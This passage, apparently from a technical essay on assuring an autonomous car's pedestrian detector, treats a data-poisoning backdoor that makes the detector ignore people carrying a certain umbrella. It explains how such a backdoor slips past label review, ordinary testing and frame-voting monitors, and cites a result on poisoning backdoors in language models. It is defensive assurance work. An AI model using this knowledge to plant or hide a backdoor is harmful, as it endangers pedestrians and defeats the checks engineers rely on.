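*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers some reassurance about backdoors planted only through poisoned labels. Such an attack works only if the model learns from labelled examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many examples could repeat that training and learn the same rule, so an attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no working backdoor had a trigger rule that the defender couldn't learn.

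This would help the carmaker mainly after an accident, because the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko's proof is about working out what sets off a backdoor, not detecting one, and it doesn't cover attacks on the random numbers. If several cars had failed to brake for people with the same umbrella, investigators could photograph that umbrella in many settings and study the archived weights. They could at least use the signature to confirm that they had the right weights.

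### Evidence for the missing goal

The carmaker could support G6 by reviewing the data, testing the detector, monitoring the cars and limiting the harm a bad detector can do.

AMLAS requires engineers to consider the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. None of these is about deliberate poisoning, but the accuracy checks would catch some of it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest, for example, having several people agree on each label and asking experts to check a sample. If an attacker had poisoned 250 of the 2 million images, the reviewers would have to examine about 1.2% of them, or 24,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

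1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

Reviewing the images at ten seconds each would take one person about 67 hours. Reviewers would also have to recognise the poisoned image, and a missing box around someone with an umbrella looks like an ordinary labelling mistake. The carmaker should therefore check whether such mistakes cluster around one annotator or supplier. Signed records of who supplied and labelled each image would make this much easier.

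Ordinary testing is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for n hours without a failure and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running another n hours without one. Showing a failure rate of one per billion hours would take 115,000 years of testing, so aircraft makers rely on other evidence that the software has few serious faults, and use tests to add to it. With a backdoor, the attacker decides when the trigger appears, so even a million hours of driving without a failure may reveal little about what the system will do when triggered.

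The carmaker should also have people try to make the detector fail, using unusual clothes, stickers and patterns. AMLAS already calls for verification data that tests a model "to breaking point", and for keeping that data from the developers. Such testing might expose a backdoor with a simple visible trigger, but it would miss one that depends on a signature hidden in the pixels.

AMLAS also requires the system to watch for errors while it is in use. In one of its examples, the car takes the majority result from several frames. If a detector were right in 80% of frames and its errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time. With a backdoor, the errors would not be independent, because the detector would miss the pedestrian in every frame that showed the umbrella. A comparison with radar would be more useful. If cars reported each case in which the radar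 detected a person and the camera did not, the carmaker might notice that many of those people had the same umbrella.

Radar could also limit the harm directly. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, 2020) gives guidance on using several different safeguards in autonomous vehicles. If the radar could detect 90% of pedestrians by itself and was allowed to apply the brakes, the car would still stop for nine out of ten people whom the camera had learned to ignore. The radar system would need its own limits on unnecessary braking. Hawkins and colleagues accept that redundancy outside the machine learning component can reduce what that component has to achieve.

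These safeguards are worth most when they fail for different reasons. In Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method, a data review that left 10% doubt and a backdoor search that left 20% would together leave

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%,

provided that the two were independent. If the search found only backdoors that the review would have caught anyway, the doubt would remain at 10%.

The method can give odd results when engineers are unsure whether two checks are independent. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, software testing gives 95% confidence and automated code analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5%. They multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two checks are different enough, and get about 89.5%. That is lower than the confidence from testing alone, so the carmaker shouldn't take such a figure too literally.

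### How AMLAS and Assurance 2.0 would record the gap

AMLAS requires a justification for the kinds of data requirement that a safety case covers. The carmaker could use this justification to explain why the four usual kinds are not enough, then add a fifth, on protection from deliberate changes. The results of the data review would go under that requirement. G6 would keep its diamond until the carmaker also had evidence from the tests and the car's design. AMLAS's log of erroneous behaviour covers bad inputs from adversaries, so the engineers could use it to describe possible triggers and how the car should respond.

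In Assurance 2.0, the engineers would attach the defeater "An attacker may have planted a backdoor before signing" to the step from the test results to the cars. They could refute it with evidence, change the car so it no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow engineers to accept a doubt only if the risk is small. A single doubt above the threshold for concern is "significant", and engineers have to eliminate or mitigate it. A doubt below the threshold is "minor", but many minor doubts may add up to too much risk. Minor doubts are "manageable" if their combined risk stays below the threshold. "Negligible" doubts are trivial even in large numbers.

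A 1% chance that a million cars will ignore certain pedestrians is surely significant. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about cyberattacks with AI, concludes that a case fails if its authors can't eliminate or mitigate a significant doubt. It also notes that the method's users must choose the threshold for significance themselves. The carmaker should choose its threshold before the data review starts, because a team with a launch date will be tempted to set it just above whatever risk remains.

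*Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind the team's judgement and the possible impact, especially when the team dismisses the doubt. For the poisoned data, the carmaker's record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | An attacker may have planted a backdoor before signing |
| Reason | The binary would still pass the signature check and the 50,000 image tests |
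| Assumptions | The image supplier's servers were secure; reviewers could recognise poisoned images |
| Possible impact | Cars fail to brake for pedestrians who carry the trigger |
| Response | Review of 24,000 images, search for triggers, independent braking by radar |
| Decision | Name of the person who accepted the remaining risk, the date and the release |

If the supplier reports a break-in two years later, the carmaker can find and reopen every doubt it dismissed because it assumed the supplier's servers were secure. Release 1.1 would still pass the signature check, so the check would not prompt anyone to do this.
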